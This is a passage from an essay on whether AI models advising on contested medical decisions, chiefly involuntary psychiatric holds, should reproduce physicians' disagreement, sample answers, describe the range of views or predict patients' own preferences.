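Other studies include some parts of such a test. Gourabathina and colleagues recorded the age, gender, race and training year of the medical students who judged their cases. But the students were all between 24 and 29, so the data could not be used to test an age persona, and the cases concerned treatment rather than conflicts between values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares public judgments of everyday moral dilemmas with those of ten models, with and without demographic personas. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) uses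 dilemmas answered by people in six languages who also completed a moral values questionnaire. The models' decisions had only a sparse and inconsistent relationship with those values.

Researchers could run part of the test now, because Chandak and colleagues have released their dilemmas and the physicians' anonymised answers. They list steering models toward different value profiles as future work. Researchers could give a model 40 of each physician's 50 decisions and have it predict the other ten, for 250 predictions in total. Rotating the hidden ten would cover all 1,250 decisions. In a second condition, the prompt could describe in words the value profile fitted to the same 40 decisions. Comparing demographic groups would still need a new panel, because 25 physicians are too few.

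## Should a model reproduce expert disagreement?

Comparing a model with a panel can show how closely the model matches the profession, but not whether it should. A researcher who wants to simulate psychiatrists needs the model to reproduce their disagreement. When a model gives advice, someone may act on the answer, and whether the model should still reproduce the disagreement is a moral question.

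### Arguments for keeping the spread

One argument appeals to fairness between reasonable views:

1. Both answers to the psychiatric case are reasonable, and neither side can prove the other wrong.
2. A model that always gives the same answer imposes one side's values on people who reasonably reject them.
3. Imposing values in this way is wrong if there is a fairer alternative.
4. Giving each answer as often as experts give it is a fairer alternative.
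5. A model should therefore reproduce the experts' split.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) defends something close to the first three steps. Gabriel starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism: even people who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who remained unconvinced, and could become a form of domination.

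Step 4 is the weak one. Gabriel considers three ways to find principles that people with different values could all accept: look for principles they already share, such as human rights; ask what they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society; or combine their views by voting or discussion. None of these leads naturally to a random draw. People behind the veil would not know whether a hold would save their life or detain them needlessly. They would probably want their own priorities to count, and Gabriel suggests, tentatively, that they would also want opportunities for human control. So the first three steps support being open about the disagreement more than sampling from it.

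The other argument is that a single model may give millions of people the same answer. Patients can now hear different views by changing doctors, asking for a second opinion, or having a care team discuss their case. Chandak and colleagues point out that patient-facing models have no similar safeguards. If hearing different views protects patients from one adviser's priorities, then a model that advises millions should vary its answers to restore that protection.

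Second opinions change outcomes. *Factors Affecting the Agreement Between Emergency Psychiatrists and General Practitioners* covers 189 cases at one French hospital in which a general practitioner had certified a patient for an involuntary hold. The emergency psychiatrists confirmed 123 of them, or 65%. The odds of disagreement were about 16 times as high when the patient was alcohol-positive. This may be because some patients had sobered up by the time the psychiatrist saw them. If so, the second opinion helped because the psychiatrist had new information, whereas asking a model the same question again adds none.

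A second opinion also works as a check. Lavie and colleagues note that a hold in the United Kingdom needs approval from two medical practitioners and a specially trained non-medical professional. In Italy, it needs approval from two physicians and the mayor. A sampled answer would replace the first opinion with another instead of presenting both for comparison.

Variety also does not ensure that patients get advice that suits them. Suppose half of patients care most about safety and half about liberty, while psychiatrists split 60–40 for the hold. If a model samples its recommendation from that split, it matches the patient's priority half the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4), the same rate as always recommending the hold. Variety helps patients when they can choose between the views. Even the variety that exists among physicians today may not help patients much, since Chandak and colleagues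 cite evidence that physicians' beliefs explain regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences do.

### Arguments against sampling

A model that samples its answers would often give different advice to patients who are alike in every relevant respect. This would treat some of them unfairly, because such patients should get the same advice and a random draw is not a relevant difference between them.

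If 60% of psychiatrists would hold a patient, her liberty depends on who is on duty tonight. A defender of sampling can say that the hospital rota is therefore already a lottery, and that a consistent model merely makes one draw for everybody. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks present practice is fair, but it doesn't justify adding a lottery where none is needed. Drawing lots can be fair when two people have equal claims to one bed, because they can't both have it, but advice isn't scarce in that way. The psychiatrist on duty can also explain her view and answer for it later, while a model that samples its answers would argue the opposite just as readily in the next conversation.

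Sampling is also easy to exploit, because people can keep asking until they get the answer they want. If the model recommends discharge 40% of the time and a hold 60% of the time, a relative who asks three times has a 78% chance of getting a discharge recommendation at least once (1 − 0.6³). A psychiatrist who fears a lawsuit and wants support for a hold has an 84% chance of getting it within two tries (1 − 0.4²).

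A separate objection is that the share of experts who hold a view does not show that it is right. Suppose, generously, that a 60–40 vote means a 60% chance that the hold is better for patients like this one. Always recommending the hold is then right 60% of the time on average, while sampling recommendations in proportion to the vote is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Over 1,000 such patients, sampling gives about 80 more of them the wrong advice on average, but it removes the 40% chance that all 1,000 get the wrong advice. This arithmetic assumes that one answer is better, which may not be true if the psychiatrists disagree purely about values.

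*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a study of real holds, suggests that facts matter more in these cases than the split among experts implies. It uses records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where patients are assigned to physicians almost at random. Some physicians hold more patients than others, so comparing their patients shows the effect of holds in cases where physicians would disagree. With invented numbers, suppose strict physicians hold 80% of their patients and lenient ones 60%, and that 2.0% and 1.8% of their patients die. The extra 0.2 points of deaths come from the extra 20 points of holds, which implies that a hold raises the risk of death by 1 percentage point (0.2/20) for patients whose hold depends on which physician they see.

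For these judgment calls, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that a hold raised the chance of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%, and the chance of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. They found signs that holds disrupted people's work and housing, which may partly explain the increases.

If that is right, physicians who chose a hold for safety in such cases were, on average, mistaken about its effects. Safety and liberty would then both favour discharge, and much of the apparent conflict of values would disappear. A model that reproduced the physicians' split would also reproduce their mistake. However, the results are preliminary and come from one county. Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, doubts that the assignment was random and that physicians affected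 outcomes only through the decision to hold. If strict physicians also arranged worse aftercare, the method would wrongly attribute the harm from that aftercare to the hold. A hold might also help this particular patient even if holds are harmful on average.

### Four policies for one patient

A psychiatrist might ask a model about the patient who told her sister she planned to take an overdose and now wants to go home. If 60% of psychiatrists would keep her in the hospital, the model could follow any of four policies.

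| Policy | What the model does | Kind of pluralism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent recommendation | Recommends the hold every time | None in the recommendation | Applies one weighting of values to every patient |
| Sampled recommendation | Recommends the hold in 60% of conversations | Distributional | Makes advice depend on chance |
| Account of the views | Gives the case for each option and its support | Overton | Leaves the hardest step to the psychiatrist |
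| Advice fitted to the patient | Recommends what her own values favour | Steerable | Needs good evidence of her values |

A consistent recommendation is the easiest to audit and correct. If better evidence shows that holds do harm in cases like this one, the developer can fix the advice for everyone at once. But the models that Chandak and colleagues tested disagreed with each other on this case as sharply as the physicians did, even though each model usually repeats its own answer. So the advice would depend on which product the hospital had bought.

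Sampling one answer at random has little advantage here, because a model can convey the same information by describing the experts' views. If it tells every psychiatrist that about 60 in 100 colleagues would hold the patient, each of them learns the full split. The figure has to come from a real panel, and a psychiatrist could still misread it as a 60% chance that the hold is right. The reasons behind the votes are often more useful than the count. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe disagreement as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how far to trust one's own judgment. Learning that well-informed colleagues disagree is normally a reason to be less confident, and knowing why they disagree helps one decide how much less.

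Fitting the advice to the patient is harder for an involuntary hold than for most medical choices. The patient wants to go home, so a model that followed only her present wish would always recommend discharge. But her settled values may differ from that wish. If she wrote a crisis plan while well, asking her doctors to keep her safe even if she objected, a hold might respect her autonomy better than a discharge would. Her values can help determine how much risk to herself she would accept in exchange for liberty, but not how large that risk is or how much danger other people should bear.

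Models may also adjust less than they appear to. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added statements of patients' values to one cancer case and one heart case and gave them to four models. The models acknowledged the values every time, but their ratings of the recommended treatment's aggressiveness shifted by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale, 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. Statements about autonomy changed the ratings least. A modest shift could sometimes be correct, and autonomy might affect how many options a model offers more than how aggressive they are. The study used only two cases and one answer per condition, so it doesn't measure how models behave in general, but it is a reason to check a model's recommendation against the patient's values.

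*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an order for combining these policies. A system should first apply legal and safety limits, then ask about missing facts. It should set out several positions, adapt to a legitimate context or refer the matter to a participatory decision only if a stable disagreement remains. For the psychiatric patient, the model would check the legal criteria for a hold, ask whether her sister can stay with her, explain where psychiatrists still disagree, and ask what is known about her priorities. If the psychiatrist then wanted a recommendation, the model could give one and state the weighting behind it.

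This seems better than any single policy, although it takes time that an emergency department may not have. Current models rarely work this way unprompted. In a small test of four models with 91 invented prompts, Bao and colleagues judged that only 13.7% of responses recognised the conflict, disagreement or missing information and handled it appropriately.

### Whose disagreement counts?

Physicians know more than most people about what a hold involves, how patients fare afterwards and what the law allows, but they don't necessarily know better how much liberty a given reduction in risk is worth. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has this kind of moral expertise. Its defenders argue that people with practice in moral reasoning, a good grasp of the facts and time to reflect should make fewer mistakes, as they do in other subjects. Sceptics reply that no one can independently check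 who gets moral questions right, and that people should understand why an act is right instead of taking it on trust.

A psychiatrist who has seen one patient die by suicide after discharge and another traumatised by being detained knows what is at stake on each side, and society can hold her to professional duties. That is a good reason to consult psychiatrists about which options are defensible, but a weaker reason to treat their split as the proportion of patients who ought to be detained. A middle position would divide the question, asking psychiatrists how likely serious harm is and asking the patient, or the public through its laws, how much risk would justify detention. If psychiatrists put a patient's risk of serious harm at 10% and her settled values imply a threshold of 20%, the advice is to discharge her, even if most psychiatrists would set a lower threshold.

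Patients also have a claim to be heard on other grounds. Bao and colleagues include among legitimate stakeholders both people with authority in a field and anyone whose welfare or rights a decision materially affects. Gabriel's argument likewise concerns everyone who would have to live with a technology's values. A panel of only physicians leaves most of these people out.

A demographically balanced panel sometimes lacks the knowledge that balance is meant to bring. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people in marginalised groups can come to know things that others miss. People gain this knowledge by reflecting critically, together with members of the group, on what the group has faced, and not through membership alone. On this view, former patients who have examined their experience of holds with others may have more to add than a demographically balanced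 set of psychiatrists who have not. A demographic label in a prompt does not supply this reflection, and there is also evidence that personas often misrepresent the groups they name.

For US psychiatrists, balancing region and beliefs about care would probably capture more of the disagreement than balancing demographics. In the survey by Lavie and colleagues, region predicted admissions, with higher rates in the Northeast and Southeast, but age, gender and race did not. *Beyond Patient Characteristics* describes an Illinois study in which psychiatrists who believed in meeting patients' basic needs were more likely to support hospitalisation, and those who believed in a right to refuse treatment were less likely to. Demographic balance may still matter for trust, particularly among communities that psychiatry has treated badly.

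Reasonable disagreement also has limits. *Long term outcomes and causal modelling*, a protocol for research on compulsory care in Norway, predicts that clinicians will agree more about patients with mild symptoms and low risk, or severe symptoms and high risk, and differ mainly about patients in between. A psychiatrist who would detain someone with no sign of danger is therefore outside the range of reasonable disagreement, as is one who relies on a factual claim that evidence has disproved or on something irrelevant, such as the patient's job.

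Popularity does not determine where the limits are. Gabriel argues that oppressive practices may need to stay off limits even where a society widely supports them. Conversely, some clinicians believe that compulsion is rarely or never justified, and a few writers want to abolish it. This minority view has serious arguments behind it, so a full account should probably include it and state what the law currently requires. The limits can also change. If other studies confirm the results from Allegheny County, holding a borderline patient to keep her alive will become harder to defend as reasonable.

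### Juries of several models

One practical proposal is to use several models as a jury. Choosing and combining the models involves value judgments, and a jury multiplies the cost and the waiting time. Chandak and colleagues leave open whether its advice would be better.

A jury that reports only the majority's answer becomes a single adviser again, one that nearly always gives the same answer. Reporting the split is useful because it shows a psychiatrist that the case is contested. But three votes out of five for the hold would not mean that 60% of psychiatrists agree, since nobody chose the models to represent psychiatrists.

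Voting can also fail to produce a stable answer once there are more than two options. Gabriel cites results in social choice theory that go back to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose three models rank a hold, a night of voluntary observation and discharge as follows:

- Model A: hold, observation, discharge
- Model B: observation, discharge, hold
- Model C: discharge, hold, observation

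Two of the three jurors prefer the hold to observation, two prefer observation to discharge, and two prefer discharge to the hold. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another, so the result depends on the order in which they vote on the options. Showing the psychiatrist all three rankings and the reasons for them avoids this problem, but then the jury only provides views, and the psychiatrist still has to decide.

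### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Another proposal replaces the experts' values with the patient's. It applies when patients cannot decide for themselves and have left no instructions. Relatives then usually have to make a substituted judgment, choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that this decision is the right one.

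When it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives identify the patient's preference only slightly more often than they would by guessing, according to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

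In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor for such cases, an idea that *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces back to 2007. The predictor would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and use traits such as age, gender, education and religion to estimate what a patient would choose. This is in effect a sociodemographic persona applied to one patient. Critics object that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient's autonomy, because what other people of the same age and gender want is not one of the patient's own reasons.

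Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor, a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, health records, past treatment decisions or answers to questionnaires. It would predict which treatment she would want, how strongly she would want it, and how she would want others to decide for her, for example how much to involve her family. She might want tube feeding even if most women like her would refuse it.

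No one has yet tested the full proposal, but *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a simpler prototype. It used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version used demographics, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used richer personal information. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. The significance of that figure depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, for example, always predicting yes would be right 65% of the time. These results also don't answer the ethical objection to demographic prediction, which doesn't depend on the predictions being inaccurate.

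In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) poses a dilemma for the personalised version. If the patient's records contain a clear statement of her wishes, relatives and doctors should read it directly, with its date and context. If the records contain no such statement, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population but may phrase its guess in the patient's style. Marchegiani therefore proposes a search tool that finds relevant statements, quotes them word for word and sorts them into those for and against a treatment.

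The dilemma is persuasive when a patient has made clear statements, but less so when the evidence is scattered. A patient may never have mentioned tube feeding but have made a dozen choices that together suggest how she would weigh independence against survival. A predictor might combine such clues better than a tired relative could. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor could also give reasons that people could check, for instance by pointing to an old email. That would make the two tools more alike, provided that the email exists and the model's prediction is actually based on it.

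Earp and colleagues accept that a predictor will make mistakes, but argue that it should be compared with relatives, who also make mistakes, or with having nobody to ask. Critics reply that a modest gain in accuracy may not justify the cost and the loss of privacy. *Patient preference predictors revisited* adds that prediction models tend to ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships.

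The psychiatric patient speaks lucidly, so she may well have the capacity to decide, in which case a prediction of her wishes should not replace what she says. If she lacks capacity, timing would matter a great deal, because what she wrote last week in despair may be a worse guide than what she wrote last year. A search tool that found her crisis plan would probably help more than a simulation of her. One advantage of testing predictors in psychiatry is that many patients recover and can say afterwards what they would have wanted. Their answers would still be imperfect evidence, because the illness or the hold may have changed their minds.
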